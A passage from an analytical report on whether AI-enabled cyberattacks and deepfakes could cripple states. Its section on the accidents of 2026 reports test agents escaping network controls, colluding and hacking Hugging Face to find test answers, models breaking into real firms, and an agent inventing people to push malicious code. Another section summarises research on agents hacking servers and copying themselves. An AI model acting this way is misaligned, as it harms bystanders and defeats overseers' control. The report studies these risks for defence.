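| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from about 6% in May. Part of the gap between reports and fixes is due to timing, because the number of reports had more than tripled since May. Almost two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some were probably false alarms.

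The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted fewer fixes, 217, with only 15 of them since September. According to the German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), 217 is the number of flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the total of 629 covers every fix that maintainers have released. KIberblick also pointed out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even 629 is a small number, and a released fix protects only the people who install it.

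Fixing a flaw is slow because someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, and write a repair that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from May, said that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average and that some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Some reports also waste maintainers' time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had looked at 34 of Anthropic's reports by November and found that 19 described no vulnerability. AI can write repairs too, but these sometimes introduce new flaws.

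Companies repair their own code faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, which Anthropic attributed to not having to go through volunteers. The speed of repair seems to depend at least as much on who is responsible for the code, and whether they have paid staff, as on the quality of the AI.

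The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. But this count omits undetected attacks and unpublished flaws, including any zero-days a government is saving for a war. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to judge its results.

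Anthropic's ledger also contains more than 1,600 duplicates. VulnCheck attributes them to delay, since the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely somebody else is to find it. If so, different searchers often find the same flaws. Each fix is then more valuable, because it probably removes a flaw that an attacker would have found, but delaying it is also more dangerous.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

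Those 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody knew how to exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, developed a working attack and reported it to the PHP Foundation. People called the pair of flaws PHP2Shell.

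Word of the PHP2Shell flaw leaked before a fix was ready. Attackers first tried to exploit it on October 17, four days before the maintainers released fixes on October 21, and mass attempts began shortly after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*; the BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency). By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no wave of real break-ins. Whittaker concluded on October 30 that website owners had largely averted such a wave.

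Defenders won this race, though partly because the flaws were hard to exploit. The defenders also caused some disruption. Japanese banks went offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction. A short shutdown is usually better than a break-in, because the owner can end it at any time. But if a frightening rumour can make banks disconnect, an attacker may be able to cause an outage without breaking into anything.

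Software projects keep long lists of known bugs that they consider harmless, and the case also suggests that AI may turn some of these into usable attacks.

A fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the new code with the old to see what changed. Attackers were using a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, about 90 minutes after WordPress released an emergency fix on July 17, 2026, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Many WordPress sites install security updates automatically, but patching is far slower elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the credit-rating company Moody's, reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

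### A flaw that nearly every system shares

Encryption is a more serious case of a shared component. Banks, phones and government offices rely on the same few methods to keep messages secret and to check that software updates are genuine. If attackers could forge the digital signatures on updates, they could get millions of computers to accept malicious software as official.

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most systems use today. Many of the replacements rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, that are thought to be hard even for quantum computers. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of lattice results found by an internal Claude model. One contained a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than exponentially as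 the problem gets bigger. The other three supported the security of some kinds of lattice system.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing data. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant methods. The US standards agency, NIST, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

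In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of unpublished discoveries about encryption already in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious these discoveries are.

Replacing a shared cryptographic method takes years, because both ends of every connection have to support the new one and some devices cannot be updated. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method used in digital signatures, was weaker than intended. The main web browsers stopped trusting it only in 2017, and NIST has given American agencies until the end of 2030 to abandon it. Britain's timetable for moving to quantum-resistant encryption, published in 2025, runs to 2035. If an AI model broke a standard outright, governments could have much less time to replace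 it. They would still have some secure channels, since an army can encrypt orders using secret keys delivered by hand, and this kind of encryption does not depend on the same mathematics.

### Why defenders cannot simply automate

Defenders might try to match the speed of AI attacks by letting AI respond without human approval. According to Martin, Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, explained in September why this is difficult. An attacker's program gets a clear signal of success or failure, because the break-in either works or doesn't, but a defender's program often gets no such signal. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad defensive move can shut down the system it was meant to protect, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

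Someone therefore has to weigh each risky action and answer for it, which takes time. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and repair weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon said making autonomous defence safe enough was still an unsolved problem.

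### Why known measures go unused

The NCSC believed that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Good practice mostly means familiar precautions: installing updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping records that show what an intruder did. This is encouraging, but the agency can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and attacks by skilled intruders are the most likely to go unnoticed.

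A week later, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the agency considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. Its advice was not new, but it wanted organisations to act faster. The advice included connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Installing fixes that quickly leaves little time for the careful testing that Chismon's argument requires, so an organisation must decide in advance which systems it can risk breaking.

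Flaws in operational technology often cannot be fixed within hours. A water company may use the same controller for 20 or 30 years, longer than its maker supports it. Installing an update can mean stopping the pumps, and engineers may have to repeat safety tests before restarting them. Many owners are also small. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve a few thousand people or fewer and have no security specialist. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency said that over 70% of the systems it had recently inspected did not fully meet legal requirements on risk and emergency planning, and that some had never changed their default passwords.

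Utilities also have weak incentives to improve security, because they pay its full cost while their customers and the state bear most of the cost of a long outage. Rules could correct this, but they meet resistance. The same agency told states in 2023 to check the cybersecurity of water systems, then withdrew the instruction within months, after several states sued. Help from AI companies may reach some of these operators. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic recruited 11 firms in October 2026 for a programme to bring Claude to defenders of operational technology. AI models can find flaws in old controllers, but operators would still have to pay for replacements.

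### Recovery

Recovery matters more to a state's survival than any of this, and most of what helps is old technology. Keeping control systems on a separate network makes it harder for an intruder in the office computers to reach equipment such as pumps. Staff who have practised running the pumps by hand can keep them going while others clean the infected computers.

Offline backups protect data that an intruder would otherwise delete, but even rich governments neglect them. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no backup because officials had considered the system too large to copy. Copies kept abroad protect against invasion as well as hacking. Estonia keeps copies of essential state records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, on servers with legal protections like those of an embassy. Ukraine changed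 its law a week before the 2022 invasion so that ministries could store data outside the country. A government that still has copies of its land, tax and population registers can go on paying pensions and settling property disputes after losing its computers.

George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, extends this thinking to the whole population in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026). After a hurricane, undamaged regions of the United States send crews and supplies to the damaged ones. An AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once, so each might have to manage without help from the others.

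Franco wants volunteers trained in first aid and rescue, local stocks of food, fuel, water and medicine, and hospitals that can treat mass casualties even when their computers are impaired. Households would get incentives to buy generators, solar panels and batteries, and would keep emergency supplies and cash. For essential systems, he borrows an American military rule called PACE, which stands for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. Every important function would have three backups, and the last might be as simple as paper and a messenger.

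He gives no costs, and some of his proposals could work against others. Solar panels keep a house lit in a blackout, but many are connected to the internet, and the attackers in Poland targeted solar farms. Stored supplies also run out. Sweden, one of the countries he uses as a model, advises households to be able to manage for a week. That would be long enough for the Texas blackout of 2021 but not for the loss of large transformers. His best ideas are useful in any emergency, so a government can justify paying for them without believing in a catastrophic AI attack.

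### Which states can afford it

Rich countries can pay for spare transformers, security staff and copies of their records, but poorer ones often depend on allies after an attack. The United States promised Costa Rica $25 million for cybersecurity in 2023, the year after the ransomware attacks there.

Access to the best defensive AI is uneven too. Glasswing's members came from a small minority of the world's countries. Under the October rules, Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the least restricted access, which covers testing of power grids and payment networks. A state on poor terms with Washington may have to rely on open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed ones, while its attackers might have access to better models.

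Poor states have some protection because a cyberattack does less damage to a ministry that still works on paper. The most exposed states may be those that moved their services online quickly and then closed their in-person counters. Albania made most public services available only online in May 2022. In July, an Iranian cyberattack forced it to take the government's main websites offline, and it had to call in Microsoft and the FBI.

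## Who would launch such an attack, and whether one could escape control

The fourth premise could prove true in two ways. Someone able to cripple a country might decide to do it, or someone might lose control of a tool they built for a smaller purpose. So far, few attackers have had both the ability and the motive for a deliberate attack. The governments that come closest to having the ability also have a lot to lose, while the groups that would welcome a country's ruin have had little hacking skill.

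### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* describes the group's activities. CISA, the American agency that helps protect infrastructure from hackers, published it with other American and allied agencies in February 2024. The group had entered the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the US mainland and in territories such as Guam, where the United States has large military bases. It had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

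Spies usually copy what they find, but these hackers mostly studied the networks and stole new passwords from time to time to keep their access. CISA and its partners concluded with "high confidence" that the group was preparing to move from office computers to operational technology and disrupt services. In one case it had reached a control system and could have entered another, though that is still far from causing a national blackout.

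One reading is that China is preparing for a war, probably over Taiwan, and would use the access to slow American forces. Singleton (2024) took this view in testimony to Congress, calling the intrusions "a preparatory step for wartime operations". The other reading is that China wants to deter the United States from fighting at all, by showing that a war would reach American homes. Singleton's testimony also offers some support for this reading, since it quotes Chinese military doctrine on sapping an enemy's morale and weakening its leaders' will to fight. American officials were divided in 2023 over whether the hackers were mainly targeting the military or civilian life, according to press reports quoted by Georgetown University (2023).

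These hackers hid for years, which fits preparation for war better than deterrence, because a threat deters only people who know about it. But the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as a warning. China publicly denies responsibility. It may have intended the intrusions as preparation for war, then found that they also worked as a threat once the Americans discovered them.

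On either reading, China would disrupt American infrastructure only in a grave crisis or a war, and its aim would be to keep the United States away from Taiwan. It would not need to destroy the American state, and trying to do so would risk nuclear retaliation. Taiwan's position is much worse, because a cyberattack there might accompany an attempt to end its independence.

### Why fear of retaliation has restrained states

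A government considering a catastrophic attack has to compare what it would gain, G, with the cost of retaliation, C, multiplied by the probability q that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates. It has reason to hold back if:

q × C > G

Retaliation by the United States could be devastating. If a government thought retaliation would do it 100 times as much harm as the attack could do it good, a chance of retaliation above 1% would be enough to deter it.

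James Andrew Lewis made a similar argument in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020). He wrote that potential attackers readily risk being caught spying but will not risk massive retaliation, because they cannot be sure that the United States would fail to identify them. He thought China and Russia could both carry out damaging attacks but had no interest in a catastrophic one. They try to stay below the level of harm that a victim would treat as a use of force.

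The lack of a catastrophic attack could mean that deterrence works, or only that nobody has been able to carry one out. Volt Typhoon is more informative because the hackers had access for years, could probably have caused at least some local disruption, and are not known to have tried.

Attackers seem to fear retaliation less when the attack is smaller or the victim is less powerful. After the sabotage of energy sites in Poland, a NATO member, the response was public blame, not military force. When Iran attacked Albania's government systems in 2022, Albania cut diplomatic relations, which probably did Iran little harm. Small states without strong allies are easier to ruin than the United States and less able to punish the attacker.

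Deterrence would also fail if a government had little left to lose. Once two countries are fighting a major war, each is already suffering much of the harm it had feared. Lewis expected Iran to attempt a highly damaging cyberattack on the United States only after deciding on a major armed conflict. A ruler who expects to be overthrown or killed may not care about retaliation.

An attacker might also believe that nobody could identify it, especially if many groups used the same open-weight AI models and left similar traces. But governments also identify hackers through human sources and intercepted messages, which don't depend on the software used in the attack. During a crisis, there may be an obvious suspect anyway.

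For states, the fourth premise is therefore unlikely to hold in peacetime but much more likely in a war for survival. But in such a war, the attacker would probably also have missiles, and a cyberattack might not be the main danger to the victim.

### Criminals and terrorists

Lewis gave two reasons not to expect a catastrophic attack from people outside government. The first was the skill required. Such an attack takes planning, reconnaissance and specialised tools, and has to hit either a few central targets or many scattered ones at once. He noted that for over a decade people had been predicting that groups outside government would have the skills in two or three years. The second was that the criminals most likely to have the skills, mostly Russian speakers, would make almost no money from a catastrophe.

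Capable open-weight models weaken the argument about skill. AI can do much of the reconnaissance and tool-building, and can attack many targets at once. By May 2026, Google had caught hackers using AI to break into computers (O'Brien, 2026, *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted over eight months, but it could not have disrupted them if the attackers had used open-weight models. George Franco observed in Small Wars Journal that the United States wanted to keep dangerous hacking abilities from terrorists and criminals, but that companies were soon using Chinese open-weight models that are easier to turn into weapons.

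The argument about motive still holds for most criminals. The gang behind the Colonial Pipeline attack said it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society, and it shut down within days as American pressure grew. But Conti, which attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry in 2022, said it was determined to overthrow the government by cyberattack. Costa Rica did not pay, and the government did not fall. Researchers who followed Conti thought the threat was mostly publicity from a gang already breaking up.

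Lewis's argument is weaker for terrorists, because losing money would not deter them. He relied instead on their lack of skill, which AI makes less of a barrier. Terrorists have achieved little through cyberattacks so far. In 2015, hackers claiming to support the Islamic State took over the Twitter account of the US military's Central Command, which was embarrassing but harmless. A group with a good open-weight model could do more, but it would still need to make the damage last, and AI has so far helped less with that than with breaking into systems.

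Spreading the ability more widely can matter even if almost nobody wants to use it. If N groups are able to attempt an attack, and each independently has a chance p of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of five governments has a 0.1% chance of launching such an attack, the chance that at least one does is about 0.5%. With a thousand groups and the same 0.1% chance for each, it is about 63%. These numbers are only illustrative, and most attempts would fail, but they show why Lewis's conclusion depended on so few people having the skill.

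### Military agents that copy themselves

A cyberattack could cause a catastrophe that its launcher did not intend if the weapon can keep attacking on its own. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) examines this risk. It defines a MAICA as a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, argue that researchers who worry about losing control of AI have concentrated on future superintelligence, and military ethicists on robots and drones, so both groups have overlooked a nearer danger.

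They argue that governments would probably design such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water, because governments already threaten infrastructure to gain leverage over rivals from the prospect of civilian suffering. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", which retaliates automatically if an enemy kills a country's leaders or cuts it off from the internet. This would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. If rivals are building agents too, each government has a reason to field its own before testing it properly.

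Losing control of such an agent is worse than losing control of a drone because the agent can copy itself to other computers, while a drone eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. The agent might copy itself because its designers built it to or because copying helps it complete its task. Dubber and Lazar imagine an agent that also splits its model into pieces, stores each piece in several places and replaces any that defenders delete. Defenders could never be certain that they had found every piece, and removing the agent completely might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

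#### Three objections

One objection is that AI agents are too fragile to work for long without human help, especially against opponents who feed them misleading information. Dubber and Lazar accept that this has some force, but reply that software can interpret computer networks more easily than a battlefield, because network traffic follows published rules and carries labels. They point out that two simple programs from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world and did more than $14 billion of damage without adapting. This shows that a program needs little intelligence to spread, though it may need much more to survive. A researcher halted WannaCry's first outbreak within a day by registering a web address that the program checked.

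Another objection is that AI models are so large that defenders would notice the copying. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have repeatedly moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large organisations without being detected quickly. An agent could also install the full model only on powerful idle machines and leave tiny programs elsewhere. This is convincing about copying, but running the model would be harder to hide because it would use the owner's processors and electricity for as long as the agent stayed there.

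States could also agree to ban these agents. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny having, and revealing one to inspectors makes it useless. Code also leaks, as when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Dubber and Lazar also fear that a ban might make defenders complacent. Even without a treaty, governments have a selfish reason to keep such a weapon under control, because an agent that nobody can remove could spread back to the country that built it, as NotPetya did when it infected Russian companies.

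#### How their assumptions have held up

In 2025, Dubber and Lazar thought that AI could already handle most stages of an attack but was weakest at the last, when an agent has to decide for itself what to do inside a network and then do it. AI has since improved quickly at this stage. Claude did most of the work in the Chinese-linked spying campaign of 2025, and the Astra models needed no human help on Zero Energy.

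Their assumption about copying has also gained support. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into a test server, install a copy of an AI model there and check that it ran. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, succeeded in 16 of 48. Claude Opus 4.6, which could not copy itself and installed another Qwen model instead, succeeded in 29 of 36. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36.

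In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and each new copy then attacked the next machine, first in Finland and then in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involved after the start.

These were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details that the agent could find once it got in. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack and made sure the machine was powerful enough to run the model. They think finding such servers on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle.

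Whether copies would multiply depends on how many suitable targets each copy can attack before someone shuts it down (n) and on the share of attempts that succeed (s):

R = n × s

The number of copies grows only if R is above 1. At the small Qwen model's success rate of one in three, each copy would have to attack more than three suitable servers. At the 6% rate that a larger Qwen model achieved on the third machine in a chain, each copy would have to attack at least 17. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in the tests. Organisations typically take 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report cited by Air and colleagues, so an agent would have plenty of time to copy itself before being detected if it could reach enough servers.

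The evidence for the self-repairing network is weaker. Each copy in these tests was a complete model on one server, so the server's owner could have removed it by wiping the server. There is also no public evidence that any state has fielded an agent that attacks infrastructure on its own, although a secret programme would leave none. The spying campaign makes Dubber and Lazar's claim that states would use such agents too early more plausible, because its operators relied on an error-prone model.

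Even if all their assumptions are right, their conclusion is about catastrophe, not the end of states. They take their definition of catastrophic risk from Richard Posner, who put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of his scale. The tsunami killed more than 220,000 people, and every country it struck survived as a state.

### The accidents of 2026

Accidental cyberattacks are older than modern AI. In 1988 an American graduate student released a program meant to spread quietly, but a design mistake made it copy itself far too often. It disabled perhaps a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. In 2026 AI companies had accidents of a new kind, in which models that were supposed to attack practice targets broke into real organisations.

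#### OpenAI

OpenAI's accident, in July, was the most elaborate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents taking a very difficult hacking test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they turned an internal server into a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. An outside review found that about 700 agents had worked together on the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

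Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was unauthorised but continued after another agent posted "GO". The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI said that its existing monitoring system would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for these tests.

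#### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems, mostly by basic means such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-ins. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

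Anthropic first described these cases as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it had found a fourth case and changed its mind. It now thought the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

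Meta disclosed a similar break-in in August, also caused by a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Willison (2026) quotes a report that the security company Irregular ran Google's test and was also involved in the incidents at the other three AI companies. If so, one contractor's mistakes may have caused several of the accidents, which would make them weaker evidence that models break out under many different conditions.

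#### How much the accidents reveal

How often models behave this way seems to depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. In a test that July, AISI deliberately allowed internet access and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst of these, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some of AISI's instructions had wrongly led the agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules, which may have encouraged them to break the rules. In all these cases, the testers had removed some of the safeguards that ordinary users face, so neither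 rate applies to everyday use.

The accidents show that an AI agent can attack an organisation that nobody meant it to attack, and that the victim may not notice. Deterrence doesn't prevent such attacks, because it works on people who are deciding whether to attack. The accidents also make Dubber and Lazar's fear of an agent escaping during development more credible. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned Meta in a published letter that a more capable future model might compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems in the same way.

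They are much weaker evidence that an accident could cripple a country. The agents were trying to get test answers, and cutting off electricity or destroying backups would not have helped them. None of the accidents disrupted an essential service or involved an agent spreading copies of itself across the internet. However, Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison also quotes, warned that AI assistants exchanging email and documents would have the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by itself. A model that sought power for its own purposes would be a different danger, closer to an AI takeover.

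The damage from a runaway agent therefore depends largely on the task its owners gave it. During a test, one of Anthropic's models attacked a real company because it had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, and some data was exposed. A military agent ordered to black out an enemy's grid could make the same kind of mistake and cut off power in a country that had nothing to do with the war.

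## Whether deepfakes could destroy a state's ability to govern

Deepfakes might stop a state from governing even while its power stations still work, because soldiers and citizens have to know which orders and announcements are genuine. So far, deepfakes have helped criminals steal money and may have influenced a close election, but no state has collapsed because of one.

### The argument in four steps

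For deepfakes to end a state's ability to govern, something like the following has to be true:

1. Convincing fakes reach enough people.
2. Those people act on the fakes, or stop believing genuine recordings.
3. Officials, courts and journalists cannot prove what is real in time.
4. The government loses its authority as a result.

How many people are "enough", and how soon is "in time", depends on what the forger wants.

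| Aim | Who has to be misled | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Give a false order | Soldiers, police or residents | Hours |
| Create a scandal before a vote | A few percent of voters in a close race | Until the polls close |
| Cast doubt on a true recording | A large part of the public | Weeks or longer |
| Impersonate an official | One person with money or access | Minutes |

Deepfakes aimed at the general public are often limited by how few people see them. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes in that campaign came from accounts with few followers and reached small audiences. Highly realistic fabricated images were rare but drew more engagement than most political deepfakes, so a count of all deepfakes may understate the effect a single convincing one could have.

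### False orders

On March 16, 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a deepfake on a Ukrainian television channel's website. In it, President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms, but his head looked too big for his body and his voice sounded wrong. The government had warned two weeks earlier that such a forgery might appear, and Zelensky responded to the fake the same day with a video of his own. There is no record of any unit surrendering because of it.

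The March 2022 deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender was crude, but that is no longer reassuring because a forger in 2026 could make a much better one. Soldiers still take orders from their commanders, though, not from a television channel's website, and a president can still contradict a forgery within hours. In June 2023 hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin on radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine, announcing martial law and telling residents to evacuate. The Kremlin quickly called it a hack, and no mass evacuation followed.

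A false order would be more dangerous if the real leader could not reply. Attackers might first cut off telephones and broadcasters, or wait until the president was seriously ill. They would also do better with soldiers who already wanted to change sides. People would still have to believe the order long enough to do something hard to reverse, such as arresting ministers. Coup plotters have long seized radio stations for much the same reason, but they usually needed troops as well.

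### A false scandal before a vote

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reported that the recording spread through social networks and chain emails and that tens of thousands of people heard it. The audio quality was poor and both immediately said it was fake, according to IPI, a press-freedom group. But Slovak law restricted election coverage in the last two days of the campaign, which made the recording harder to rebut.

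Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won by about five percentage points, although exit polls had put Šimečka ahead. Some newspapers asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, give several other explanations for the result. Distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so he may never have been behind. Many Slovaks have long felt close to Russia, and websites had been spreading pro-Kremlin stories since at least 2010. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording did play a key role by mobilising disenchanted voters, but describes its analysis as speculative.

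The size of Fico's lead also counts against the idea that the recording decided the election. His party won by almost 148,000 votes, so about 74,000 people would have had to switch from Šimečka's party to Fico's to account for that margin. That would be most of the people who heard the recording, if the figure of "tens of thousands" is right. The audience may have been larger, because prominent politicians passed the recording on and nobody can count how often people shared it in private messages.

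Even if the recording decided the election, it changed the government but left the constitution intact. The recording might have been more dangerous if Fico had lost. More than half of Slovaks already believed false stories about election manipulation, and it would have given his supporters apparent proof that the other side had cheated.

### Doubt about a true recording

President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and spent months abroad, while his government said little about his health. In a televised New Year address he looked stiff and barely blinked, and some opponents suggested the video was a deepfake. On January 7, 2019, a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and declared that the address had increased doubts about whether he could do his job. Loyal forces defeated them within hours.

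Experts who later examined the video found no evidence that anyone had used AI to alter it, and a stroke could explain Bongo's appearance. The soldiers complained that he was unfit to govern, which viewers might have concluded from a video they knew was genuine. Official secrecy had also made people suspicious, and his family had ruled since 1967. In August 2023 the army did overthrow him, without a suspicious video to prompt it, shortly after officials declared that he had won a disputed election.

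#### The liar's dividend

Because people know that convincing fakes exist, a person can benefit by dismissing true evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested for it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version of the response stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

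Both versions of the false denial increased support for the politician when people had read about the scandal. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false denial. When people had watched the scandal on video, only one of four tests found a benefit, for the version that blamed opponents, just after the 2022 midterm elections. The denials generally did not reduce trust in the media.

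Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find that a politician clearly benefited from calling a genuine video a deepfake. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech, with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants rated the politician's leadership at a little over 4 out of 7 if the politician called the clip a deepfake, and about 3 if the politician apologised.

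But an apology admits the offence, so part of this gap may come from the harm done by apologising. The researchers attribute only about a sixth of it to people believing that the video was fake. Most participants were students judging foreign politicians they were unlikely to know. The dividend seems real, but its size for video is still unclear.

#### How much doubt would be reasonable

Suppose R genuine recordings and F fakes are circulating, and investigators expose a share d of the fakes. If they never reject a genuine recording by mistake, the chance that a recording they have not exposed is genuine is:

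P = R / (R + (1 − d) × F)

If 10 recordings are genuine, 90 are fake and nobody checks them, the chance that any one of them is genuine is only 10%. If investigators expose 95% of the fakes, the chance that a remaining recording is genuine rises to about 69%, and if they expose 99%, to about 92%. Recordings can therefore still be useful as evidence when most are fake, but only if the checking is very good and people trust whoever does it.

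Sudan is a harder case because that trust is scarce. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) argues that people there reject true material as fake mainly because of their political loyalties and identity. In 2023, for example, many Sudanese thought the paramilitary leader Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo was dead and that his recordings were AI fakes. He then appeared in public with several African leaders. But by then Sudan was already in a civil war, which had begun as a power struggle between Dagalo and the head of the army.

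Working institutions can settle such doubts quickly, as they did in South Korea. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television in December 2024, the opposition leader Lee Jae-myung at first told his wife that the video had to be a deepfake. He soon learned that it was real, and parliament voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration.

### Impersonating officials

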